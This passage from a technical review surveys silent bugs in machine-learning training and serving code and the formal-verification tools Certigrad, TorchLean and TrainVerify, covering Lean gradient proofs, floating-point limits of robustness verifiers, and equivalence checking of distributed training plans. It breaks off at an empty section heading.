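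Gu and colleagues classed a bug as a precision bug when the logic was correct and rounding alone spoiled the result. A proof that treats numbers as exact, as TrainVerify's does, would miss all of these bugs. In about half of the 70 cases, developers found the fault by comparing the engine with another framework, so checking against a reference is already common, though mostly after something has gone wrong.

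### What failures cost

In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 428 failed training jobs on a large cloud company's platform between May 2023 and April 2024. The jobs averaged 72.8 billion parameters and 941 accelerators. Crashes during training made up 57.5% of the failures, and 21.3% happened before training began. In 16.6%, the job hung, slowed down or otherwise misbehaved. Hardware faults were the most common cause, followed by users' mistakes, though the company withheld the exact shares.

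Wen and colleagues cite the same study's finding that failures users had passed on to the platform's engineers took 34.7 hours on average to diagnose, and that 41.9% took more than a day. Nearly all of these failures were visible. In 89.9% of them the engineers had to read through logs by hand, and a silent bug may leave nothing in the logs. The average for silent bugs is therefore probably higher, although nobody seems to have measured it. Individual cases suggest the same. A vLLM bug lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30%, and Gu and colleagues report that developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause, a misused attention setting. Lu and colleagues describe a loss-scaling bug in Megatron-LM that also took months to locate.

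Failures also waste GPU time, and how much depends heavily on when they happen. *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) covers 4,960 failed jobs on Philly, a computing platform at Microsoft. According to Wen and colleagues, failures during model evaluation made up 24% of a sample of 400 but used 81% of the sample's GPU time, roughly 13 times as much per failure as the rest. A quick check before the run could save most of this time if it tested for the right errors.

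*Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) reports that failed jobs used over a third of the GPU time on Philly, but only 9.3% on Helios, a cluster at the Chinese company SenseTime. Neither figure includes silent bugs, because a job that finishes with the wrong weights counts as a success.

A visible failure usually loses only the work since the last checkpoint and the time needed to recover, but a silent bug can make the entire training run worthless. Jiang, Li and colleagues note that a hardware failure during the training of BLOOM lost 1.5 hours of training on average, plus 5 to 10 hours for recovery.

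### Bugs missing from the counts

All of these studies count only bugs that somebody noticed. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* describes TransFuzz, a tool that adapts old bug reports into tests for similar functions. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch that nobody had reported. The researchers found that 74% of them had been in the code for over three years, and that comparing results on a CPU and a GPU could not have revealed 96% of them. When Wen and colleagues checked training frameworks at Amazon, 32 of the 61 problems they found were silent. Both teams were looking for silent bugs, so neither result gives the true share of bugs that are silent, but the 14% to 24% from public bug reports is probably too low.

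Public reports also exclude most bugs found inside companies. Neither OpenAI's reversed reward nor Anthropic's serving faults would have appeared in any of these samples. The leading laboratories have large private codebases, and there is no good public estimate of how many bugs, or what kinds, this code contains. The laboratories may test their code more carefully than open-source projects do, but fewer people use it and report bugs.

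A simple count also gives the gradient accumulation error the same weight as a misworded error message. Tambon and colleagues dealt with this by assigning each bug one of four threat levels. PyTorch's developers mark some issues as high priority, and silent bugs look much more important by that measure. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong outputs from the compiler alone made up 19.2% of high-priority issues in one year, almost as many as compiler crashes. A method that reaches 10% of bugs could therefore be well worth having if that 10% included the bugs that ruin long runs.

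### Eight classes of bug

The studies classify bugs in incompatible ways, some by symptom and others by cause or component. Grouping bugs by the kind of mistake in the code is more useful for judging specifications. A bug can belong to more than one of these groups, and plain installation failures belong to none.

- **Shape and type:** a tensor has the wrong dimensions, or its numbers are in the wrong format.
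- **Gradient and loss:** the program computes the wrong objective, the wrong gradient or the wrong update. OpenAI's reversed reward and Hugging Face's wrong denominator are both of this kind.
- **Data and labels:** the model receives the wrong examples, tokens or targets, as when Colossal-AI's loader repeated its prompts.
- **Parallelization:** the version spread over many devices computes something different from the single-device model.
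- **Compiler and kernel:** the model code is right, but the optimised code that runs on the chip computes something else. Anthropic's faulty approximate top-k is an example.
- **Checkpoint and configuration:** the program saves or loads the wrong state, or runs with settings that don't fit the model or the machine. The Keras model that lost its accuracy on reloading belongs here.
- **Numerical precision:** the formula is right, but rounding or overflow spoils the result.
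- **Hardware:** a chip, network link or storage device fails or returns wrong data, whatever the software does.

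## Certigrad and TorchLean: writing the training code in a proof assistant

A programmer can write training code in a proof assistant, beside the theorem the code must satisfy. Certigrad did this in 2017 for a small training system, and TorchLean does it in 2026 for a much larger library modelled on PyTorch. Both use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Their theorems are mainly about gradients, and TorchLean also builds tensor shapes into its types.

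### A proof that fails

Selsam and colleagues proposed replacing testing with proof in the usual cycle of coding, testing and debugging. If the program is wrong, the programmer gets stuck trying to prove a false statement, then repairs the program and tries again.

Their small example is softplus, the function log(1 + exp x), which some networks apply to their intermediate values. The specification requires a function f that equals the derivative of softplus for every real number x. Suppose a programmer writes f(x) = 1/(1 + exp x). In Lean, the programmer builds a proof from short commands called tactics, and Lean displays what is left to prove after each one. In this case the tactics replace each name with its definition and then apply the standard rules for differentiating logarithms, exponentials and sums. They leave this equation:

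1 / (1 + exp x) = exp x / (1 + exp x)

No tactic can prove it, because it is false for every x except 0. But its right side is the correct gradient, so the programmer can fix the bug by copying that formula into f. The same tactics then complete the proof.

A test would miss the error only at x = 0, where both formulas give 0.5. At x = 1, for example, the wrong formula gives 0.27 and the right one gives 0.73. For a function this simple, a proof therefore has little advantage over a test on a few random numbers.

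Proof helps more when a formula comes out of a long derivation. Selsam and colleagues imagine a programmer who needs the average of log N(x; 0, 1), the logarithm of the standard normal density, when x itself comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The programmer works out a formula by hand to avoid computing the integral numerically. In one dimension, the correct formula is

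−½ (σ² + μ² + log 2π)

but the programmer writes −μ² in place of +μ². The result is then too high by exactly μ², an error that vanishes when the mean is 0. This average appears in the training of variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into a few random numbers and then reconstruct it. There it helps to keep μ near 0, and with the wrong sign it would push μ away. The programmer could discover the error by comparing the formula with an average over many random draws, but would still have to search the algebra for the faulty step. Lean would reject that step.

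### Certigrad's theorem

Certigrad trains models that users describe as stochastic computation graphs, in which each node is an operation and some operations draw random numbers. The loss is the sum of the values of the graph's last nodes, averaged over all possible draws. Certigrad's main theorem is that the gradients from its backward pass equal, on average, the gradient of this loss.

For example, suppose a program draws noise ε with mean 0 and variance 1, computes z = θ + ε, and has the loss z². The average loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. From each draw, the program computes 2(θ + ε) as its estimate of the gradient. If θ = 3, the true gradient is 6, but a draw of ε = 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of ε = −1 gives 4. A tester would need many draws to confirm that the average is 6, and the noise could easily hide a small systematic error. The theorem guarantees that the average equals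 the true gradient, so no draws are needed to check it.

The theorem holds for every graph that meets four conditions:

- Every node has its own name, and each of the last nodes is a single number.
- The operations that need a derivative have one, whatever the random draws.
- The averages in the theorem exist as integrals.
- Differentiating the average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives.

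Selsam and colleagues discovered that the first two conditions were missing when they could not complete the proof, and added the other two after correcting their axioms. They also wrote a program that tries to prove the conditions automatically for a particular model, and it succeeded for a variational autoencoder.

They began the proof before they had a working program. Their first backward pass simply returned zero, and they used the unproved goals to work out what each branch should return instead. The resulting version was slow and handled one parameter at a time. They then wrote a faster one that stores intermediate results, and proved that the two versions agree. The code for storing results was short, but it contained two mistakes, one conceptual and one syntactic, and they found both while proving this. The lemmas they proved afterwards revealed no further mistakes.

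They also proved that two common rewrites of a model leave its loss unchanged. One replaces part of a random estimate with an exact formula, as in the example with the sign error. The other replaces a draw from a normal distribution with a draw from the standard normal distribution, which the program scales by σ and shifts by μ.

### Certigrad's cost and trusted base

To test whether a proved system could be practical, Selsam and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, in both Certigrad and TensorFlow. On two CPU cores, the loss fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data. Lean checks the proofs once, during development, so they don't slow training. But most of the running time goes into multiplying matrices, which Certigrad leaves to the Eigen library. The comparison therefore shows that the Lean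 code around Eigen adds little delay for a small model on a CPU, but not how Certigrad would perform on GPUs.

The paper doesn't give the number of hours or lines of proof. Selsam and colleagues say the method increased their workload "substantially", but they found the work less mentally demanding because they no longer had to keep track of how all the parts fit together. They later realized that they had removed every bug before proving most of the lemmas. If that is typical, a partial proof could give much of the benefit for far less work, though nobody would know at the time that the last bug was gone.

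The theorem rests on axioms about real numbers, gradients and integrals, and it is easy to write a false one. Suppose someone assumes x/x = 1 and forgets to exclude x = 0. Then

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

and from 0 = 1 a proof of anything follows. Selsam and colleagues deliberately left such exclusions out of their first draft to save time. When they put them back, the theorem needed more conditions but the program didn't have to change.

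They also assumed that Eigen and the C++ code connecting it to Lean are correct, and that each built-in random number generator matches the formula for its distribution. Finally, the theorem is about real numbers, but the program runs on floating-point numbers, which only approximate them.

### One graph for running, differentiating and verifying

TorchLean addresses a problem that Certigrad did not have. To prove something about a trained network, people usually export it from PyTorch to another format and analyse the exported copy, but an operation may behave slightly differently in the copy than in PyTorch. George and colleagues therefore translate each model into a single graph and use that graph to run the model, differentiate it and prove things about it. Each node holds an operation, the numbers identifying the nodes that supply its inputs, and the shape of its output. The graph has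 no loops, so there is always a valid order in which to compute the nodes.

The graph can use real numbers for proving theorems, floating-point numbers for running, and intervals for computing bounds. For example, if x is between −1 and 2, then max(x, 0) is between 0 and 2. George and colleagues used such bounds on a simple classifier of digit images, which correctly classified 349 of 360 test images. For 318 of them, they verified that the answer stays correct if every input value changes by up to 0.02.

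The translation has been only partly proved correct. For a restricted class of programs, George and colleagues proved that the graph gives the same result as the source program. For other programs, they proved that any single run corresponds to some graph with the same values and gradients.

Their theorem about gradients is

backprop(G, x, s) = J(x)ᵀ s

where G is the graph and x stands for its inputs, including the weights. J(x) is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and s gives the weight of each output in the quantity to differentiate. A loss is a single number, so s = 1 and the right side is the ordinary gradient.

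George and colleagues first prove that each operation's backward rule matches its derivative. For multiplication by a matrix W, the backward rule is multiplication by Wᵀ. A single general argument then extends the result to any graph made of such operations. It covers values that the graph uses more than once, where it is easy to make a mistake. For example, if the loss is a² + 3a, the two terms contribute 2a and 3 to the gradient. At a = 2, the backward pass has to add 4 and 3 to get 7, but a program that overwrites the first contribution with the second returns 3.

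The theorem excludes 0 as an input to ReLU, max(x, 0), because the function has a corner there and no derivative. It also excludes division by zero, logarithms of numbers that aren't positive, and ties between the inputs of a maximum. TorchLean still returns a fixed value at a corner, chosen by convention.

Certigrad assumed its gradient rules as axioms, whereas TorchLean uses Mathlib, a large Lean mathematics library that defines derivatives and proves the rules. But TorchLean's theorem is narrower in that it applies to a fixed graph, with any random mask already drawn, and does not cover Certigrad's averages over random draws.

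When George and colleagues wrote their paper, they had not yet proved the gradients correct for pooling layers or the masked blocks of GPT-style models. The project's later documentation, TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes proofs for nearly every operation in the library and an automatic check that fails if a proof is missing. The library accepts only proofs that relate the backward pass to the derivative of the forward pass, because a proof that the backward pass equals itself would be worthless. The documentation uses softplus as an example, as Certigrad's paper did, and a single tactic now proves the gradient correct. If the formula is wrong, the tactic fails and prints the equations it couldn't prove.

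TorchLean's proofs do not cover the GPU kernels. TorchLean's own code, written in Lean, sets the order of the backward pass through the graph and combines the gradients of the individual operations. But on a GPU, those gradients and the tensor values are computed by LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library. George and colleagues specify what each GPU operation should compute and assume that it does so, an assumption they test. A faulty GPU kernel could therefore give a wrong gradient without contradicting any theorem.

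### Shapes as types

TorchLean makes the shape of a tensor part of its type, so Lean rejects a program with mismatched shapes before it runs. Ordinary addition requires two tensors of exactly the same shape.

This is stricter than PyTorch or NumPy, which automatically stretch a smaller tensor to fit a larger one (broadcasting). Suppose a model predicts 1 and 2, the targets are also 1 and 2, and the loss is the average squared error. If the predictions have shape [2] and the targets have shape [2, 1], NumPy's subtraction produces a 2 × 2 table of every prediction minus every target. The table contains 0, 1, −1 and 0, so the loss is 0.5 even though the predictions are perfect. In TorchLean, the programmer must write the broadcast explicitly and provide evidence that the shapes allow it. TorchLean's *BugZoo Catalog*, a collection of known kinds of bug restated in Lean, includes this one.

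Shape types also prevent some mix-ups between weights. TorchLean's optimizers pair each weight tensor with a gradient of the same shape, which George and colleagues say makes whole classes of mix-ups impossible to write. The types rule out a mix-up only when the shapes differ. The query and key matrices in an attention layer often have the same shape, so the types alone would not catch a swap between them.

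Most of the shape bugs in Chen and colleagues' sample crashed the program. Shape types would mostly save time on these bugs, because the programmer would see the error before starting a run. They could also catch some of the silent shape bugs. But a team would have to write its model in Lean to use them, whereas the 2021 static analyzer for tensor shape errors examines existing PyTorch scripts. If shape errors are the team's only concern, using the analyzer would take much less work.

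### PyTorch programs and known bugs

TorchLean can also accept some existing models. A user adds one line, `@torchlean.compile`, above a model or function written in PyTorch or in JAX, Google's framework. On the first call, TorchLean records the computation as a graph and checks it. If the graph contains an unsupported operation, the user gets an error.

According to TorchLean's *torch.export / FX Graph JSON Import*, a successful import guarantees that the library supports every operation, each operation has the right number of inputs, the graph has no loops, and the shapes are consistent. The project's documentation warns that these checks don't prove that the graph matches the Python program. George and colleagues point out that it might not, because recording a run can miss a branch that the program didn't take that time. After the checks, PyTorch runs the computation and uses its own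 backward pass, so the theorem about TorchLean's gradients doesn't apply.

The models in TorchLean's import test are small, such as simple convolutional networks and single attention blocks. TorchLean's *PyTorch Round-Trip* describes a separate way to move trained weights back into Lean for three families of model, the largest of which is a transformer encoder. The import fails if Lean requires an 8 × 2 matrix and receives a 2 × 8 one.

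Hugging Face's gradient accumulation error would probably have passed all of these checks. Every tensor had the right shape, and the error was in how the training loop combined the losses of several micro-batches. `@torchlean.compile` normally records only the model, not the loop. Even if someone had written the whole loop in TorchLean, the gradient theorem would have guaranteed only that the code computed the exact gradient of the incorrectly averaged loss. To catch the error, they would also have had to prove that splitting a batch doesn't change the result.

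TorchLean's published examples don't include a newly discovered bug in existing code. The three bugs in George and colleagues' paper are small constructed cases, and the twelve entries in the TorchLean catalog describe kinds of bug that other people had already reported. One entry comes from a PyTorch issue about a loss that is averaged over all labels except those marked to be ignored. If every label in a batch is ignored, PyTorch divides zero by zero and returns NaN ("not a number"). In TorchLean's version, the programmer has to choose a result for that case. Another entry is about a PyTorch attention layer that ignored the setting for hiding later tokens when the user also asked for the attention weights. The corresponding theorem is that later tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

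Some of the theorems are trivial. One entry gives token numbers a type that allows only numbers below the vocabulary size, and its theorems then confirm that they are below that size. The catalog calls them "almost tautological". They are still useful as precise statements of what the code should do. But they are about definitions in Lean, so they can reveal a bug in PyTorch only if somebody compares PyTorch with those definitions.

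### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A program can satisfy a theorem about real numbers and still fail on a computer. For example, the gradient of softplus is exp x/(1 + exp x). At x = 100, exp x is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the computer replaces exp x with infinity, divides infinity by infinity and gets NaN. The formula 1/(1 + exp(−x)) correctly gives 1, even though the two formulas are equal for every real x and the same theorems about real numbers hold for both.

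Rounding can also break a verified property without any overflow. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, examined proofs that small changes to an image cannot change a network's answer. They used the verifier MIPVerify, small networks for two image datasets, and five PyTorch implementations of convolution. They took 64 images that MIPVerify had reported as safe, 32 from each dataset, which gave 320 combinations of image and implementation.

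They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just confirm that it was safe, and searched for an allowed change that brought the network closest to a different answer. Then they made random changes of less than a millionth to the resulting image, looking for one where rounding changed the network's answer. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases, 32 of them with Winograd, the convolution algorithm with the largest rounding errors. MIPVerify also rounds its calculations, so some of the error came from the verifier and some from PyTorch.

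An attack is easier if the attacker can choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with two output scores, a quantity u and the constant 10⁻⁷. The verifier CROWN proved that u is always 0 for the inputs in question, so the constant should always be the higher score. But in all five implementations, they found inputs for which rounding raised u above 10⁻⁷ and changed the network's answer.

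CROWN and MIPVerify did not account for rounding. Some verifiers do, by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that this isn't enough. These bounds always contain the exact result, but the deployed network computes a rounded result, which may lie outside them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity fooled every verifier they tested with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. Such a network can switch its behavior using a sum such as 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰, whose result depends on the order of the additions.

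Someone had to search for all of these failures. The darkened images were as close as possible to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, and an ordinary image is unlikely to be that close. This doesn't reassure a user who worries about attackers, because an attacker could search for such images deliberately.

Jia and Rinard discuss several possible remedies and the problems with each. One is to verify a slightly larger range of changes than necessary, but without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows how much larger the range has to be. Another is to verify in exact arithmetic, but then the network has to run in exact arithmetic too, and they knew of no deep learning library that offers this. A third is to calculate bounds on the rounding error in a particular implementation, but these may no longer hold if someone switches to a faster convolution algorithm or a less precise number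 format.

The most complete remedy is to restrict the numbers in the network. Suppose every intermediate value is a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Then every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the rounding error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of the additions. The drawback is that the network's numbers have to be this coarse. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) considers the same problem for guarantees that rely on a limit on how fast a network's output can change.

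TorchLean defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, including the rules for rounding, infinities and NaN. George and colleagues proved that its basic operations give the correctly rounded real-number result as long as nothing overflows. They have not proved that any actual chip behaves this way, so a theorem that relies on a chip must state this explicitly as an assumption. The later documentation describes a tactic that proves bounds on the rounding error of an operation, and gives a bound for a whole transformer block under stated conditions.

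TorchLean's bit-level arithmetic is far too slow for training. In one experiment by George and colleagues, searching for weak points in a small neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

Rounding matters less for training code than for a robustness guarantee, because optimizers already work with noisy gradients. Selsam and colleagues argue that numerical errors are a separate, well-understood problem that other methods can rule out. Bug counts partly support this. Numerical mistakes were rare among the framework bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, but precision caused a larger share of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues found in serving engines. A theorem about real numbers is therefore relevant to most bugs in the code's logic, but it can't replace numerical tests.

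### Code that nobody runs in production

The record so far supports the objection that Certigrad and TorchLean prevent bugs in new code, while the bugs that cost companies money are in PyTorch, Megatron-LM and vLLM. The clearest examples of real bugs these proofs have caught are the two mistakes Selsam and colleagues made in Certigrad itself. George and colleagues say TorchLean isn't meant to replace existing training frameworks or match their speed. None of the proofs discussed here covers training across many GPUs, where the bugs counted in the TrainVerify paper occurred.

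New programs written to be verified can become production code, as the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler did. But machine learning frameworks change constantly, and every new operation in TorchLean needs a definition, a shape rule and a proof of its gradient before the theorem covers it. AI-written proofs may greatly reduce this work.

Another option is to write the model in Lean and generate code for ordinary tools. One developer's project, listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, began by training networks entirely in Lean, with outside libraries only for matrix multiplication. It worked for networks as large as ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, but performance was poor. The next version used about 1,100 lines of Lean to generate JAX programs, which ran well on GPUs, but JAX computed the gradients with no proof that they were correct. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the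 same developer's companion book, describes machine-checked gradients for layers that include convolution and self-attention, with code for the GPU compiler generated automatically. This brings proved gradients closer to fast hardware, though users still have to trust the compiler and the GPU.

A team can also use the proofs without running any Lean code in production. Engineers who write a backward pass by hand for a new GPU kernel can first state the formula in Lean and prove it correct with TorchLean's tactic. This takes much less work than moving a whole model to Lean. It would catch a wrong sign or a missing factor in the formula, but not a mistake in turning the formula into GPU code.

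TorchLean's operations could also help with that as references. The project's tests already compare them with PyTorch and GPU code. Normally a mismatch doesn't show which side is wrong, but if TorchLean's gradient formula has been proved correct and the difference is too large to be rounding, the bug is most likely in PyTorch or the GPU code. Proofs about new code could therefore help find bugs in code that people actually run, although the project hasn't yet published an example.

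## TrainVerify: proving that a distributed training plan matches the model

Unlike Certigrad and TorchLean, TrainVerify works with an existing training framework and covers training across many GPUs. It compares the model its developers defined, as if for a single device, with the plan for distributing it over hundreds or thousands of GPUs.

### One plan at a time

A proof about an entire training framework would have to cover every model, every way of dividing it and every combination of settings the framework accepts. Lu and colleagues say that a training stack has millions of lines of Python, C and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. The proof would also soon be out of date, because new parallelism techniques appear so quickly.

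TrainVerify instead checks what the framework produces. Before a run starts, some frameworks write out an execution plan, which lists all the operations and messages that each device carries out in one training step. The code that chooses a good plan may be very complicated, but the plan is a finite graph of operations with textbook definitions. TrainVerify can check the plan without examining that code, just as someone can check an unreliable calculator's claim that 391 ÷ 17 = 23 by multiplying 17 by 23.

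This makes maintenance much easier than it is for the seL4 kernel. If developers change how a framework searches for plans, they run TrainVerify again on the new plan instead of repairing a proof. But each result applies to only one plan, so a team that changes how it divides the model has to repeat the check, and a bug in the framework can go undetected until somebody checks a plan that it affects.

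### Parallelization equivalence on four GPUs

Let t be any tensor in the single-device model, and t₁, …, tₙ its pieces on the different devices. Lu and colleagues call a plan parallelization equivalent to the model if, for every tensor t and every input x,

t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ t₂(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x)

where ⊕ stands for the way the pieces combine. Usually the pieces are copies, which must all equal t, or slices to join together, or partial results to add up. Data parallelism produces slices of the batch and copies of the weights, while tensor parallelism often leaves each GPU with a partial result. Pipeline parallelism mainly adds messages between devices.

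Lu and colleagues illustrate the definition with one step of a backward pass on four GPUs. GPUs 0 and 1 handle the first half of the batch, and GPUs 2 and 3 handle the second half. Within each pair, the two GPUs share a layer. The layer receives a gradient gy and multiplies it by its weights w to get gx, the gradient it passes on. Suppose that for one example in the second half, gy = (3, 1) and w = (1, 5). A single device would compute

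gx = 3 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 8

GPU 2 has the first number of each pair and computes r₂ = 3 × 1 = 3. GPU 3 has the second and computes r₃ = 1 × 5 = 5. The two GPUs then perform an all-reduce, an operation in which a group of GPUs add up their values and each receives the total. Afterwards both must hold 8. Different bugs violate different equations:

| Bug | What happens | Equation that fails |
|---|---|---|
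| The neighbouring layer slices the gradient differently | GPU 3 receives 3 instead of 1 | gy = (gy₂, gy₃) |
| GPU 3 uses the wrong slice of the weights | The partial results are 3 and 1, which add up to 4 | gx = r₂ + r₃ |
| The all-reduce is missing | The GPUs are left with 3 and 5 | gx = gx₂ = gx₃ |
| The GPUs collect their values without adding them | Both GPUs hold the list (3, 5) | gx = gx₂ = gx₃ |
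| All four GPUs join the all-reduce, and GPUs 0 and 1 contribute 2 and 4 | Both GPUs hold 14 | gx = gx₂ = gx₃ |

(The paper writes the first equation with a plus sign, which would suit partial results, but the pieces of gy in this example are slices.)

A check that GPUs 2 and 3 hold the same value would catch the missing all-reduce, because their values, 3 and 5, differ. It would miss the last bug, because both GPUs hold 14. Parallelization equivalence rules out both bugs because it also requires the value to match the single-device model's.

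### From two programs to a set of equations

Lu and colleagues built TrainVerify on nnScaler, the framework that automatically determines how to divide a model. nnScaler traces the model's PyTorch code, recording its operations as a graph. It then produces one plan for a single GPU and another for many. A PyTorch trace normally contains only the forward pass, so the graphs also need the backward pass, the weight update and measurements such as the overall size of the gradient.

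TrainVerify replaces the numbers in each tensor with unknowns and each operation with its algebraic definition. In the four-GPU example, let gy = (p, q) and w = (u, v). GPUs 2 and 3 must then both end up with pu + qv, but without the all-reduce, GPU 2 has only pu. A solver can return a counterexample in which all four unknowns are 1 and GPU 2 has 1 instead of 2. TrainVerify first tries to show that two expressions are equal by simplifying them, which is fast, and calls the full solver, Z3, only if that fails.

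People have to write the definitions. Lu and colleagues took 32 hours to define 40 operations, in about 500 lines of code. A new kind of model needs more definitions only if it uses operations that haven't been defined yet.

TrainVerify also needs the **lineage** to determine which expressions to compare. The lineage records which part of the original tensor each piece represents and whether the pieces have to be added together. nnScaler has this information while it divides the model but normally discards it afterwards, so Lu and colleagues changed nnScaler to keep it.

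For a deep model, the expressions would become too long for any solver, because each layer's expression contains those of all earlier layers. **Staged verification** avoids this by cutting both graphs into short stages at tensors that have a lineage. Suppose a stage ends with a tensor h, which two GPUs hold as partial results h₁ and h₂. TrainVerify proves h = h₁ + h₂ for that stage. In the next stage, it assumes this equation and treats h₁ and h₂ as new unknowns, leaving out how the GPUs computed them. If the outputs of every stage match whenever its inputs match, the whole plan matches the model.

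TrainVerify can check many stages at once, so its check of one stage may rely on an equation it is still checking in another. The reasoning isn't circular, because data flows through the graph in only one direction and TrainVerify accepts the plan only if every stage passes. For an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, checking the stages in parallel took less than 18 seconds, compared with more than 90 seconds when checking them one after another.

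Some plans deliberately differ from the model. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. To reduce communication, its training code restricts each token to experts on some of the machines. This is an approximation, so a strict equivalence check would fail. A user can tell TrainVerify to check the exact version instead, but then the proof doesn't cover the approximation that actually runs.

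### Shape reduction

Even a single stage can contain millions of unknowns. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices gives about 17 million results, but all of them come from the same formula, applied to different rows and columns. TrainVerify therefore checks a version with smaller tensors that have the same number of dimensions.

Tensors that are too small can hide a bug. Suppose the model computes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … and a faulty plan computes only a₁b₁. The two results agree for vectors of length 1 but differ for vectors of length 2. TrainVerify therefore keeps a size of at least 2 in any dimension that a matrix multiplication sums over.

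A size of 2 also helps to show whether a plan reads the right inputs. Suppose that, counting from 0, output i should depend on input i, but a faulty plan uses input 2i. The model and the plan both use input 0 for output 0, so a tensor of size 1 would not reveal the mistake. For output 1, the model uses input 1 and the plan uses input 2. If the input position always follows a linear formula mi + b, a plan that matches the model at i = 0 and i = 1 must match it at every i, because two points determine a line.

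The theorem behind shape reduction generalises this to any number of dimensions. It concerns operations of the form

y[i] = θ(x[τ(i)])

where θ is the formula for one output and τ(i) lists the positions of the inputs it uses. The positions in τ(i) must be linear formulas in i, possibly with a constant added. If two such functions give equal outputs for every input at all positions whose coordinates are 0 or 1, they are equal on tensors of any size. Lu and colleagues prove a separate result for operations such as sums, where agreement on two numbers extends to longer lists by induction.

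The theorem requires both graphs to have this regular form. A plan with an error only at position 1,000 would not have it, and a check on small tensors would miss the error. Some correct operations, such as looking up the vector for a token or finding the k largest values, also lack this form, and TrainVerify handles them separately.

The small tensors must also have compatible shapes. For example, a dimension split across eight GPUs must still divide into eight slices. For each stage, TrainVerify collects these constraints and searches for the smallest sizes that satisfy them all.

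### Results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Lu and colleagues checked plans for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and three of DeepSeek-V3. They generated the plans on a machine with four GPUs and verified them on another with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs in the plan | Data × tensor × pipeline parallelism | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 512 × 1 × 1 | 0.2 |
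| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 16 × 8 × 4 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 64 × 8 × 16 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 16 × 4 × 2 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 16 × 8 × 4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 32 × 8 × 8 | 9.0 |

The largest DeepSeek plan only approximates the one DeepSeek used, because nnScaler can't combine kinds of parallelism the way DeepSeek did. Still, nine hours on one machine is very little compared with training. Lu and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about two months on 2,000 GPUs and cost about $6 million, and that training Llama 3 took about three months on up to 16,000 GPUs and cost about $100 million.

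Shape reduction makes tensor size almost irrelevant to verification time, so the parameter counts are less impressive than they look. When Lu and colleagues increased layer width from 1,024 to 16,384, the verification time hardly changed. It depends instead on the number of layers and the number of pieces. The two smaller Llama plans both use 512 GPUs, but the 70-billion-parameter plan took twelve times as long to check as the other. It has more layers, divides them in three ways, and processes the batch in 32 micro-batches instead of one.

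Verification time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers or data-parallel copies, as long as the solver has enough memory and processors. With many-way parallelism, the number of unknowns in a stage can grow quadratically, and the solver's work can grow at least as fast. For the largest DeepSeek plan, the average stage took the solver 69 seconds, and memory limits allowed only 10 stages to run at once instead of 30. Much more finely divided plans could therefore be hard to verify even if the model were no bigger.

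### Old bugs and new ones

To test whether TrainVerify catches real mistakes, Lu and colleagues chose 14 of the parallelization bugs they had counted in Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler. They reproduced each one in nnScaler's code or directly in a plan for the smallest Llama 3 model on eight GPUs. TrainVerify rejected all 14 faulty plans, each within a minute. Two had a broken order of operations, which could be detected before any algebra, and two others produced tensors of the wrong shape. Detecting the remaining ten required the equivalence check.

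This is good evidence that the method works for many kinds of parallelization bug once they are in a plan. But it can't be used to estimate how many such bugs TrainVerify would catch, because Lu and colleagues picked the cases and left some kinds out of scope. TrainVerify checks for errors in communication, device groups, slicing, and the scaling of losses and gradients. It also detects scheduling errors that change the result, such as combining the gradients before the last micro-batch has finished. It doesn't check the memory buffers that hold the gradients, so it can miss a bug where the code updates only some of those buffers in the last step, because the plan can still be correct.

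TrainVerify also revealed three kinds of fault that nnScaler's developers hadn't known about and then confirmed:

- **Wrong positions.** Llama 3 uses rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. In nnScaler's example code, a wrong annotation allowed a plan to cut a text into pieces without cutting the table of positions to match. Each piece was then treated as the start of a new text. If two GPUs shared a text of 2,048 tokens, for example, the second GPU would number its tokens from 0 instead of 1,024.
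- **Duplicate outputs.** Two operations in a plan both claimed to produce the same tensor. Their values were equal in the cases that Lu and colleagues saw, but a later change to the plan could have made them interfere.
- **Missing sources.** Some tensors in the backward pass had operations that used them but none that produced them. The code that nnScaler generated from these plans happened to work anyway.

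Only the wrong positions would have damaged a model. They are a typical silent bug because the tensors have the right shape and the model can still learn from the scrambled positions.

### What the proof takes for granted

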